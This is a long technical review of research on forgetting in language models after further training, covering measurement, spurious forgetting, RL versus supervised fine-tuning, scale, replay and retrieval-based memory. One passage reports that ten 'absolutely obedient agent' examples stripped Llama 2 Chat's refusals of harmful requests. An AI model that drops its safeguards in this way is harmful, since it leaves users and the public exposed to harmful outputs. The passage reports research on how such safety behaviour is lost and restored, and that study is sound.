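Average scores can hide a good deal of forgetting. As Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out, remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore compared models question by question. An answer that goes from right to wrong counts as forgetting, and one that goes from wrong to right counts as a gain. (They call the gains "backward transfer", a narrower use of the term than the usual one.)

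Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly both before and after training, but 100 answers went from right to wrong and another 100 went the other way. The average has not moved, yet the model has forgotten 10% of the test. Some of those changes are luck. If the model got 300 questions wrong and guesses fail three times in four, it must have guessed on 400, and 100 of its right answers were lucky. With accuracy a and k options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the forgetting due to chance as:

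(1 − a before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a after) = 0.3/3 × 0.3 = 3%

That leaves 7% as forgetting. The correction is arguably too small, since a model that guessed again on the same 400 questions would turn 75 lucky answers into wrong ones, not 30. In practice, the remaining noise seems modest. Intellect-2 showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% gains after a last round of training that apparently hardly changed the model.

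Harmon and colleagues applied the method to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public tests. The table shows some of their results as percentages of all questions, corrected for chance. The second column shows the most a model could have lost.

| Starting model and further training | Known before | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, more pretraining on code | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
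| Qwen2.5 7B, more pretraining on mathematics | 60.4 | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general instruction-following | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, step-by-step reasoning (QwQ) | 72.3 | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, small reasoning set (s1.1) | 74.3 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, large code-reasoning set | 62.4 | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, large set of mathematics solutions (OpenMath2) | 54.5 | 28.8 | 4.2 |

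Models trained on a broad mixture, or only briefly, mostly gained at least as many correct answers as they lost. Large-scale narrow training was much worse, and OpenMath2 lost more than half of the correct answers it could have lost. Harmon and colleagues conclude that training in stages does not automatically erode earlier knowledge, and that widely used methods cause far less forgetting than the literature had suggested.

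The losses also varied by subject. After instruction training, Llama 3.1 lost 25% of the questions in a category called "culture" and 21% in general knowledge, but gained 19% in mathematics. The culture figure sounds worse than it is because that category contains only two tests, one about sports and one about film recommendations.

When Harmon and colleagues read individual answers, they found that many failures had little to do with knowledge. Models trained on code reasoning gave a number when the instructions asked for a letter, or put the answer inside a Python program. A coding model asked to name a US president might answer and then keep writing code. Much of the apparent forgetting in the coding models disappeared once the prompt included a few worked examples of the required format. Many of the gains probably also came from models getting better at following the test's instructions,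 so they are weak evidence that the models had learned new facts.

Multiple-choice tests may also miss the abilities that suffer most. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on example answers cut scores for general abilities, such as following instructions and understanding other languages, by 33.2 percentage points on average. Losing either of these abilities can ruin a response. One of the paper's tests asks a model to solve a mathematics problem while following a rule such as writing only in lowercase letters, and a model that solves the problem in capitals fails. *CapTrack* (2026), which examined models after training on legal and medical material, likewise found the greatest damage in robustness and default behaviour, and less in factual knowledge.

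### Whether the knowledge is erased or hidden

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the fact in its weights. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment that could distinguish facts a model had lost from facts it stored but failed to produce. They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer, and trained a new language model on statements about 100,000 of them. Next they trained it to answer questions about those same people. This first task only taught the model to use facts it already had. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 people it had never encountered.

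Accuracy on the first task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. To find out whether the model still contained the facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained it briefly on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining questions gave no information about the test answers, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. The model scored nearly 100% when retrained at step 150 and 96% when retrained at the end of the second task.

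So the model had kept nearly all of the facts but could no longer use them to answer that kind of question. Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting". They also found that the first 150 steps of training on the second task changed the weights along almost the same directions as the first task had, which suggests that those steps mainly undid what the first task had taught the model about answering. Later steps changed the weights in quite different directions.

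The same pattern appeared in a real chatbot, Llama 2 7B Chat. Training it ten times on ten examples that told it to be an absolutely obedient agent lowered its score on a test of refusing harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it ten times on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then raised the score to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the invented biographies, because refusing is a simple habit that ten examples might have been enough to teach again.

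Spurious forgetting still matters to the person using the model, because an assistant that cannot use a fact is no better, in the moment, than one that has lost it. Somebody also has to notice the failure and retrain the model. But the repair takes much less training than teaching everything again, as Hetherington and Seidenberg also found with their small arithmetic network in 1989. Premise 3 is much weaker if most of the sudden collapse is repairable.

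The 4% that did not come back may matter more for a system meant to learn for years. If every new task permanently erased 4% of what was left, half would be gone after 17 tasks, though the experiment did not establish that the rate of loss stays constant.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how a network can lose access to a fact without erasing it. In a language model, questions of the same type, such as "where is this person from?", produce partly similar internal signals. So when the model trains on new people, the part of each update that the new examples have in common also shifts its responses about every person it had already learned about.

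Suppose a model is asked where someone from its earlier training data comes from. It gives Paris a score of 5, Rome 3 and Boston 1, so it correctly answers Paris. It is then trained on new people who all come from American cities, which raises the score of every American city by 6, whoever the question is about. Boston now scores 7, so the model answers Boston. But Paris still scores higher than Rome, so the model has kept the information about this person, and subtracting the 6 would restore the correct answer.

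Palit and colleagues did the equivalent with a language model that they had trained on invented biographies. When they subtracted the shared shift from its scores, the collapse disappeared and only a slow decline remained. That decline, which on this account is the only truly catastrophic part, comes from changes specific to each fact that accumulate and do not cancel out.

The old facts sometimes came back while the model was still training only on new ones. The explanation involves normalisation, a standard step that keeps the overall size of the internal signal constant. As the shared shift grows, the part of the signal that identifies each person therefore shrinks. This does not harm the new task at first, because the model has not yet learned who comes from where. Once it has, the shift interferes with the new answers too, so training removes it and the old facts reappear.

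This recovery depends on the new material. Palit and colleagues also trained the open language model OLMo 2 1B on two kinds of new fact. Its recall of old facts collapsed, recovered and then slowly eroded when the new facts were random details about invented people, but never recovered when they were about real products and their manufacturers. They think this is because the type of product helps predict the type of manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful and training doesn't remove it. In both cases, removing a single direction from each weight update brought back most of the old facts. If their explanation is right, the regularities that help a model learn new facts quickly can also keep it from recalling old ones. However, they tested only one pretrained model, and the two kinds of fact differed in other ways.

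Further training can damage a model's abilities as well as its access to them. In *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) estimated which weights in a 3-billion-weight Llama model matter most for summarising text and for completing code. The important weights for the two tasks overlapped little when they trained a separate copy on each task, but overlapped more when they trained one copy on both in turn. Learning the second task therefore probably altered weights that the first relied on, although the overlap alone does not prove that this caused the forgetting.

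### Full networks and large steps

A network also has to overwrite something when it runs out of room. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) starts from earlier estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits of information per weight, which is at most 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million weights.

In one study, researchers trained small models on English and then on Spanish, adding a penalty for any change in the models' predictions on text like their original training data. A model trained on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight before the Spanish began learned Spanish without getting worse at English. Another, trained on 17,000 tokens per weight, had little capacity left and could improve in Spanish only by getting worse at English. With a strong penalty, the smallest and most heavily trained models never reached the target level of Spanish.

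This is the clearest case of real overwriting, and it could matter commercially. Developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight so that they are cheap to run, and those models may have little room for anything new. It is less clear that the largest models are close to full, since bigger models in these experiments forgot less for a given level of performance.

The size of the training steps also affects how much a model forgets. Marek and colleagues trained models to the same level of Spanish and found that smaller steps did less damage to the models' English. But halving the step size roughly doubled the number of steps, and below a certain size, smaller steps brought no further benefit. Mixing in text generated by the model itself, a form of replay, let them use large steps while avoiding most of the loss. Nearly all of this work used models with 46 million weights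 or fewer, and most of the experiments added only one new task.

### Copying answers and learning by trial and error

Developers mostly fine-tune language models in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers someone else wrote. In online reinforcement learning, it learns from rewards given to its own answers.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods in *RL's Razor* using Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open language model. They trained copies of it on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then measured forgetting with six tests unrelated to the training, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming. They also taught a robot-control model to pick up a can and checked whether it could still open and close drawers. Because poorly chosen settings could make either method look bad, they trained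 dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities.

Reinforcement learning improved the model at the new task while leaving its scores on old tasks almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial losses on the old ones. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even a small improvement from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on the old tasks.

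Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to how far training moves a model's outputs from those of the original. They measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives answer y the probability p(y), and the fine-tuned model gives it q(y), then:

KL = Σ p(y) × ln(p(y)/q(y)), summed over all possible answers

The result is 0 if the two models agree exactly, and it grows quickly when the new model rarely gives an answer that the original often gave. Take the request "Name a French city" and suppose that the original model can give three answers, one of them wrong. One copy trains with a reward for any French city, and another trains on examples that all happen to say Lyon:

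| Answer | Original | Reward for any French city | Examples that all say Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Lyon | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| Geneva (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Total correct | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| KL from original | 0 | 0.18 | 1.64 |

For the rewarded copy, the sum is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.72) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.24) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.04), or about 0.18. Both copies are right 96% of the time, but the other copy has moved about nine times as far from the original. Training had to remove that copy's preference for Paris, even though the preference wasn't a mistake. The rewarded copy kept Paris three times as likely as Lyon, and no other model that is right 96% of the time could be closer to the original.

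Reinforcement learning tends toward the first kind of solution because it works with answers the model already gives. To test whether closeness was what mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small image network that had learned to tell even digits from odd ones and to recognise clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used. The size of the weight changes accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it.

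When supervised fine-tuning used the set of correct labels closest to the network's original outputs, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. So training a model to copy examples can protect old knowledge as well as reinforcement learning does, if the examples are close to what the model would have produced anyway.

The relationship was looser in the language models, where KL accounted for 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues proved, for a simplified case, that reinforcement learning finds the nearest successful solution, but the proof uses KL measured in the opposite direction, from the new model to the original. They do not know why a large shift on the new task damages unrelated abilities.

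Later work complicates the contrast between the two methods. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning has a bad reputation largely because developers choose the settings that score highest on the new task. With settings chosen to protect old abilities as well, supervised fine-tuning nearly matched self-distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs. This suggests that some of the reported forgetting is avoidable without a new method, but it does not refute Shenfeld and colleagues, who had compared many settings and used reinforcement learning. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting after both kinds of reasoning training, though they compared finished models and did not control how the developers had trained them.

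Reinforcement learning can also make a model forget parts of the task it is training on. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes how this happens even when the training problems never change and arrive in random order. Common methods have the model attempt a problem several times and compare each attempt with the average. If every attempt succeeds, none is better than average, so the problem provides no training signal. Updates from other problems can then gradually reduce the model's ability to solve it.

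Usually some attempts then start to fail, the signal returns and the model relearns the skill. But if all eight attempts fail, the model again has nothing to learn from. If its chance of success has fallen to one in a thousand, only about 0.8% of groups of eight will contain a correct answer, and it may never recover the skill by practice alone. Shuffling protects language models fairly well during pretraining, but it is less reliable here because the model's own performance determines which problems it learns from.

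### Laboratory sequences and released models

Most of these experiments used open models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and the largest that Harmon and colleagues tested had 32 billion, so the results can't be applied directly to frontier models. Luo and colleagues found more forgetting in larger models, while Harmon and colleagues generally found less, but the two studies used different training and measured forgetting differently.

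The task sequences are artificial too. Luo and colleagues used a single order of five tasks, switched abruptly from one to the next, and continued regardless of what happened to scores on the earlier tasks. A competent developer would watch those scores and change the training when they fell, so this kind of study is likely to overstate the forgetting that developers have to live with. Harmon and colleagues collected models that somebody had decided were good enough to release. Versions that forgot too much probably stayed private, so this kind of study is likely to understate how much forgetting developers have to prevent.

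Neither kind reveals much about a model that learns continually on the job, which might need hundreds of updates. Small losses could add up, or later training could reverse them. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on a sequence of eight varied tasks, accuracy on some earlier tasks fell, occasionally to zero, and then rebounded during later ones. A single test after the last task would have missed this. Eight tasks are also too few to show a long-term trend.

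Frontier laboratories could supply better evidence, but they publish little about how they update their models. Outsiders can compare two versions of a commercial model, but they usually cannot tell whether the company continued training the old one or trained a new one from scratch, how much old data it mixed in, or what it had to fix before release. New versions rarely seem to lose major abilities, which could mean that forgetting is mild at that scale or that companies spend a great deal of money preventing or repairing it.

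## The reply from scale, mixed-in old data and retraining

A company can accept premise 3, that networks overwrite old learning, and still expect to reach AGI. Larger models have more room for new material, and mixing a little old data into further training prevents most of the loss. If damage still builds up, the company can train a new model on all the old and new data. On this view, forgetting makes better models more expensive but doesn't stop anyone from building them.

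Nathan Lambert is more optimistic still. In a reply to Patel on his blog, Interconnects, he wrote that he expects continued scaling to yield something indistinguishable from human learning. He doesn't expect models to learn the way people do and sees no need for it. He compared AI development to aviation, writing that the industry is no longer trying to build a bird but to get from the Wright brothers' aeroplane to the 737 as fast as it can.

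His reasons have little to do with overwriting, though. Lambert calls Patel's complaint "a systems problem rather than a learning problem", because he knows of nobody who has put all the relevant material from their job into a form that a model can easily read. GPT-5 Pro estimated that everything on his blog came to only 500,000 tokens, few enough for an existing model to take in at once, but he had never tried giving it all to one. He expected better tools for this in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027. He agrees that current language models are "hopeless" at continual learning without memory features.

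So by scaling he mostly means better models making better use of longer prompts. His forecast could come true even if every network forgot as badly as McCloskey and Cohen's did, and solving forgetting would not guarantee it. Whether larger models and mixed-in old data reduce forgetting is a separate, experimental question.

### Whether larger models forget less

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) found in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* that larger pretrained models forget less. They pretrained image classifiers on about 14 million pictures, taught each one to distinguish aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and then taught it five other classes. A model with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first five classes, while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent. In an earlier study, a network without this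 pretraining lost almost 40% on the same sequence, and 5% even with replay.

Larger networks forgot less only if they had been pretrained. Networks that learned the two tasks from scratch forgot about the same amount whatever their size. Ramasesh and colleagues think overlap is part of the explanation, as it was in the two-weight model. Pretrained networks represented different classes with more distinct internal patterns, and the patterns were more distinct in larger networks. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) cites another possible reason, that pretraining leaves the weights in a flatter region, where changing them does less harm.

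Luo and colleagues reported the opposite trend after training language models on five writing tasks. These are the scores, in per cent, for four sizes of BLOOMZ before the first task and after the last:

| Weights | Knowledge | Reasoning | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2 → 23.8 | 47.4 → 42.0 | 36.8 → 27.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7 → 24.5 | 48.3 → 45.0 | 42.7 → 30.1 |
| 3 billion | 30.0 → 24.3 | 56.2 → 47.0 | 48.3 → 31.4 |
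| 7.1 billion | 33.1 → 25.6 | 59.2 → 49.2 | 48.8 → 33.1 |

On the knowledge test, where guessing scores 25%, the smallest model started only about two points above chance and the largest started eight above, which accounts for much of the trend in the first column. In the other two columns, the larger models generally did lose more points, but the largest still finished with the best score on every test.

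The two studies also measured different things. Ramasesh and colleagues mostly tested whether a model kept a small task it had just learned, and they compared the best trade-offs each model could reach with several step sizes. Luo and colleagues used one step size throughout and tested what happened to general abilities from pretraining. When Ramasesh and colleagues tested how well their own models kept the pretraining task, the results were much worse. Larger size protected vision transformers fairly well but hardly helped an older design. After fine-tuning on pictures of house numbers, the largest vision transformer fell from 47.7% to 30.2% on the original pretraining task, and the smallest fell from 27.2% to 0.9%. The largest model of the older design, with 62.6 million weights, fell from 44.6% to 0.3%.

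Newer results don't show a single trend either. Shenfeld and colleagues found that larger language models start out with better general abilities, but that models of every size lost substantial old ability when supervised fine-tuning brought them to high accuracy on science questions. *CapTrack*, which covers seven models with 4 to 80 billion weights, reports no consistent link between size and forgetting. On standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following, its 80-billion-weight model seemed unharmed by legal training, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. By contrast, *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes robot-control models whose forgetting score fell from 0.11 to slightly below zero as they grew from under 20 million weights to about 330 million. Those models had no pretraining, which Ramasesh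 and colleagues had found necessary for this effect, though this was only a first look at a few models.

Size probably helps by providing spare capacity, but this seems to be only one of several things that determine forgetting. Marek and colleagues compared size with replay directly and found that replay made a much bigger difference.

### How much old data a model needs

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, derived a formula for the effect of old data. They pretrained five language models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights. Then they fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, including emails, mathematics problems and scientific papers, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens and mixing in between 0% and 5% of pretraining data. They measured forgetting by the pretraining loss, which is higher the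 worse a model predicts text like its original training data. Their 1,500 runs fit this formula:

L = L₀ + A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

L₀ and L are the pretraining loss before and after fine-tuning, D is the number of unique new tokens, N is the number of weights, and p is the share of old data in the mix. The other five letters are positive constants, fitted separately for each kind of text. More new data increases forgetting, and a larger model reduces it.

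Old data enters the formula as a multiplier on the size of the model. For scientific papers B is 544, so with 1% old data the multiplier is 1 + 544 × 0.01 = 6.44, and the model forgets as little as one with more than six times as many weights. With the constants for scientific papers (A = 1,523, α = 0.74, β = 0.30), the middle term of the formula comes to the following after fine-tuning on 30 million tokens:

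| Old data in the mix | 41 million weights | 1.27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.049 |
| 1% | 0.16 | 0.012 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.004 |

A rise of 0.62 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a little over half the probability it gave before. With 1% old data, the figure is about 86%. The constant E adds another 0.06 in every case. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to fine-tuning steps that are larger than those at the end of pretraining and undo some of the last gains from pretraining. Old data doesn't remove this increase. For the larger model, it is bigger than every other figure in that model's column.

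The formula's predictions were off by 0.49% on average. When Bethune and colleagues fitted it only to models with up to 334 million weights and 3 million new tokens, it still predicted the pretraining loss of the larger runs to within 0.83%. But these errors are percentages of the whole loss. If the loss is about 3, an error of 0.49% is about 0.015, more than the rise of 0.012 in the table. The formula is therefore better evidence that forgetting is small than a measure of its exact size.

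Their rule of thumb is that 1% old data is enough. Training on one billion new tokens then requires about ten million old ones (10 million ÷ 1,010 million ≈ 1%), for a total of 1.01 billion. Their largest model was pretrained on 100 billion tokens, so retraining it from scratch with the new material included would mean processing 101 billion tokens, a hundred times as many (assuming one pass through the data).

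A billion tokens is about 33 times the amount tested, though, and the middle term for scientific papers would be nearly three times as large as with 30 million. Mixing in 1% old data helps most where the new material is least like the old. From the published constants, it cuts the middle term to about a half for Wikipedia articles, a quarter for scientific papers and less than a twentieth for mathematics problems.

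Much larger updates seem to need much more old data. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), Llama-style models learned English, French, German, Arabic and Japanese in turn, from 100 billion tokens of each. Each new language therefore added as much text as the original training used. Making old text 25% of every batch was a better use of computing power than enlarging the model, but raising the share from 25% to 50% was a worse one. A 25% share means processing about 33 billion old tokens for every 100 billion new ones, which adds considerable computation but far less than retraining from scratch each time. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that 10% replay preserved a substantial amount of a model's earlier factual knowledge.

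Replay may even help a model learn the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that mixing general web text into fine-tuning improved small models' performance on the new task as much as having up to 1.87 times as much new data would have. For computer code, the equivalent was only 1.09 times as much. In models with 8 billion weights, replay raised success at navigating websites by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. Replay helped most when the new material was scarce and had barely appeared in pretraining, which is also when a developer has most reason to fine-tune.

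However, the choice of old data matters, and many people who fine-tune a model never had access to its training set. In *CapTrack*, replacing legal training examples with general ones from another public collection improved some abilities and harmed others. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and mixed in pretraining text from a different model family. With the usual training objective, this caused more forgetting than using no old data, perhaps because the substitute text was new to the model. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on the same text almost eliminated the forgetting.

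### Text the model generates itself

When the original training data is missing, a language model can generate text that resembles it. Marek and colleagues gave the small Llama model only the marker that begins a document, and it produced the opening of a clinical trial report, a passage about the history of Cinderella, and some Python code. With the same penalty, this text protected the model from forgetting as well as the substitute data did.

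Marek and colleagues showed the effect more starkly in a tiny model, which they trained to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add with a remainder, one task after another. Under ordinary training, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed. In another run, they froze a copy of the model before each new task, used it to generate examples of the earlier tasks, and mixed these into the new training data. The model then forgot nothing, even though they had stored no old examples.

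Those tasks were known in advance, whereas a deployed model has thousands of abilities that nobody has listed. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) therefore tested whether rehearsing some abilities protects others. They had a frozen copy of the model write practice questions and answers for four familiar tests, then measured forgetting on four others. When a model with 4 billion weights learned to classify opinions in Chinese, its average score on the second group fell by 4.3 points without this replay and rose by 1.1 points with it. The model learned the new task equally well either way. Rehearsing only one test barely helped, so the variety of the practice material mattered.

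They also counted how many previously correct answers on the second group of tests stayed correct after medical training with replay. The share was 88.7% for the model with 0.6 billion weights, 93.3% for the one with 1.7 billion and 96.0% for the one with 4 billion, another sign that size can help. Some of the answers that became wrong had probably been lucky guesses.

Replay can reduce new learning when it takes the place of new examples. With room for only 256 examples, Cho and colleagues used 59 for replay. The worst loss on any test in the second group shrank from 1.6 points to 0.7, but the gain in medicine also shrank, from 1.2 points to 0.5. That comparison used only two runs per method, so the exact numbers are uncertain. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that recent replay and fine-tuning methods for language models, including rehearsal on synthetic text,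 still have to balance new learning and old abilities against the extra data, computation or components they need.

A related method, self-distillation, rewrites the new training material instead of bringing back the old. In the version described in *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026), a frozen copy of the model takes a question with an example answer and rewrites the answer in its own words. The model then learns to respond that way from the question alone. The rewriting keeps the content but stays close to what the model would write anyway, which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that closeness to the original outputs protects old abilities.

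A model that rehearses with text it generated itself cannot rehearse what it has already lost, and it also rehearses its own mistakes.

### How developers update their models

The most thorough way for a developer to use new material is to train a new base model on old and new data together. This avoids forgetting in the strict sense, because the model doesn't learn the old data before the new. According to *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment*, developers typically retrain from scratch in this way when new data arrives, and continued pretraining on large amounts of new text is less common because it is hard to do well.

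Developers can sometimes get most of the benefit without restarting. Many now save specialised material for the end of pretraining, when training steps become smaller, a practice called mid-training. In Kotha and Liang's experiments, mid-training used the new data between 2.8 and 9.9 times as efficiently as fine-tuning a finished model. They suggest that developers release a copy of each model from just before that final phase, so that others can add to it without undoing the refinement that Bethune and colleagues' constant E represents.

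The cheapest option is another round of post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes such an update to the open model Nemotron 3 Super. The developers mixed their new examples with some of the model's original, public post-training data and with conversations and worked reasoning that the unmodified model had generated.

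Later rounds of training can also repair damage from earlier ones. In *CapTrack*, Llama models trained on example answers about law followed instructions 13.5% less well than before. A further round, which taught them which of two answers was better, cut the loss to 1.7%. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) suggests why such repairs can work. Small models trained on an artificial grammar soon stopped using rules that no longer appeared in their training text, but their internal representations of those rules deteriorated only after much longer training. A developer who frequently tests a model therefore has some time to restore a habit before the model loses the knowledge behind it.

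### Whose learning this is

A critic can accept all of this and still object that the developer, not the model, is accumulating knowledge. Suppose a model that edits Patel's podcast learns that his audience dislikes long clips. To get that lesson into the weights, the developer would have to obtain the session, recognise the lesson in it, turn it into training data and release another model, perhaps months later. Every other customer would receive the same weights, including podcasters whose audiences love long clips. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the more ordinary example of someone who writes a paper with a language model and has to put that paper back into the prompt before starting on a sequel.

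Patel makes the objection in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Companies now build practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He is puzzled that people who expect AGI soon are also enthusiastic about this work, which would be pointless if a model could soon learn such skills on the job.

That dilemma is overstated. Schools teach children to read even though employers will train them later, and a developer may likewise want to teach common skills once, centrally, before a model starts any particular job. A lesson trained into a model's weights also reaches every user at the next release, whereas what a new employee learns in two months mostly stays with that employee. Central control also protects users from each other. Transformer points out that people with bad intentions could easily teach a model racism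 if it updated on everybody's feedback.

Forgetting also doesn't explain why updates take months. If 1% old data is enough, protecting a model from forgetting adds about 1% to the computation for each update, and a company could train a separate copy on each customer's documents. Bethune and colleagues chose their range of data sizes with roughly that use in mind. The bigger obstacle is the expense of preparing, testing and running so many versions.

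Frequent updates would be much harder for replay to handle than these experiments were. If a model goes through 100 updates of a billion tokens, each with 1% old data, the last update has ten million tokens to represent the original pretraining and the 99 earlier updates. Divided equally, that is 100,000 tokens for each. Small losses could also add up over so many updates, and a sequence of five languages is too short to tell whether they would.

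The reply is strong against the claim that overwriting makes progress impossible, because developers can add knowledge to a model or its successor, and the work this takes looks manageable for the updates they make now. The reply is much weaker if these methods are meant to replace learning on the job, because replay preserves what a model has learned without determining what it should learn next. Replay also can't use experience that the developer never sees, such as a client's private records. Unless a copy of the model is trained for that client, anything learned from those records has to stay outside the weights, in something the model can read.

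## The reply from retrieval, notes and long contexts

Training can overwrite only what the weights hold. If a company keeps new knowledge in text and shows the model the relevant part when needed, the weights don't change, so nothing in them is lost. People who give this reply accept premise 3 but dispute premise 4, the claim that no workaround makes up for the overwriting. The reply also partly answers the complaint that only the developer learns, because a client's notes can stay private and still change what the model does for that client the next day.

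Sarabadani and Tajvidiyan (2026), in *DYNA*, give a very pure version of the reply. They connected a frozen Llama model with 8 billion weights to a growing database of events, and argued that the model was safe from catastrophic forgetting because it could never change. They are right about the model, but their system also deletes old events, and events with few links to others, to keep the database manageable. Someone who asks about a deleted event is no better off than if training had overwritten it. They report about 7% less forgetting than with fine-tuning, which is surprisingly little for a system whose weights never change.

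### Learning from the prompt

The simplest way to use outside text is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to information in its prompt while its weights stay the same. Suppose a user gives a model a firm's private invoice codes, with 41 for freight and 52 for repairs, and asks how to file an invoice marked 52. The model can answer even though the codes weren't in its training data.

It does so through a mechanism called attention. As the model processes each token, it compares that token with the earlier ones and scores how relevant each is. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and then mixes in information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. If the entry for 52 scores 4 and the entry for 41 scores 0, the share for 52 is:

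e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e⁰) = 54.6 ÷ 55.6 ≈ 0.98

Almost all the information therefore comes from the entry that says "repairs". A real model repeats this process many times, in many layers. The model learned how to look things up during training, and the prompt supplies the thing to look up. Adding a thousand more codes to the list would not damage the weights, but deleting the list would remove the new ability completely, as happened to the improvements Patel saw within a session.

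Deleting nothing and letting the prompt grow takes a lot of computation. With full attention, the model compares every token with itself and all the tokens before it, which makes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons for n tokens, or about n²/2. A prompt of 1 million tokens needs about 500 billion comparisons each time the model applies attention, and one of 10 million needs about 50 trillion, a hundred times as many. Once the model has read the prompt, it compares each new token it writes with every earlier token, so the number of comparisons per new token rises only tenfold.

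Developers have several ways to reduce the computation that long contexts require. They can store the results of reading a prompt, so that the model doesn't process the same opening again for the next question. They can also restrict many layers to recent tokens, or to a small set chosen by a quicker calculation. If each token were compared with only 4,000 others, 10 million tokens would need 40 billion comparisons instead of 50 trillion. Other designs replace some attention layers with a running summary of fixed size, so the computation in those layers grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

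Compaction shortens the text itself. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes it as periodically reviewing a long conversation to identify what is worth keeping, and notes that it works only within a single conversation. The Claude Code summaries that frustrated Patel are an example of compaction.

All of these methods except storing results save money by ignoring or discarding something. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) accordingly treats choosing what goes in the prompt as a problem of getting the most use out of a limited number of tokens. Longer prompts postpone the choice of what to keep, but a system that works for years will still have to make it.

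### Retrieval and saved notes

Retrieval selects text before the model reads any of it. In the standard version, software splits a collection of documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. It converts the user's question the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and puts them into the prompt. A more capable agent can run its own searches, read the results and decide what to search for next.

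Retrieval works well when a single passage contains the answer, but less well when the answer depends on how several passages fit together. For example, ordinary retrieval may return reports of two events in any order, with nothing to show which happened first. Sarabadani and Tajvidiyan therefore stored links such as "before" and "after" between events and had the software follow them, which made answers about the order of events about 5% more accurate.

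Agent memory consists of notes, files or programs that an agent keeps for itself from one session to the next, whereas retrieved documents usually come from somebody else. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) divides the work into four steps, taken from Richmond Alake, a guest on Bronsdon's podcast. The agent saves something, finds it when it becomes relevant, gives it to the model in time to affect what the model does, and later corrects it. For example, if a user mentions being vegetarian, a program outside the model writes this down and passes it to each new conversation. If the user later starts eating fish, a person or program has to change the note.

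Each step can fail separately. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle in a test. Its software loaded only six memory entries before each puzzle, and the right rule was among them on 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available (26%). On the other occasions, the agent could not use the rule even though it was still stored.

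Loading everything isn't a good solution either. Claude Code automatically loads at most the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file. According to its documentation, the model follows instructions less reliably as the instruction files get longer.

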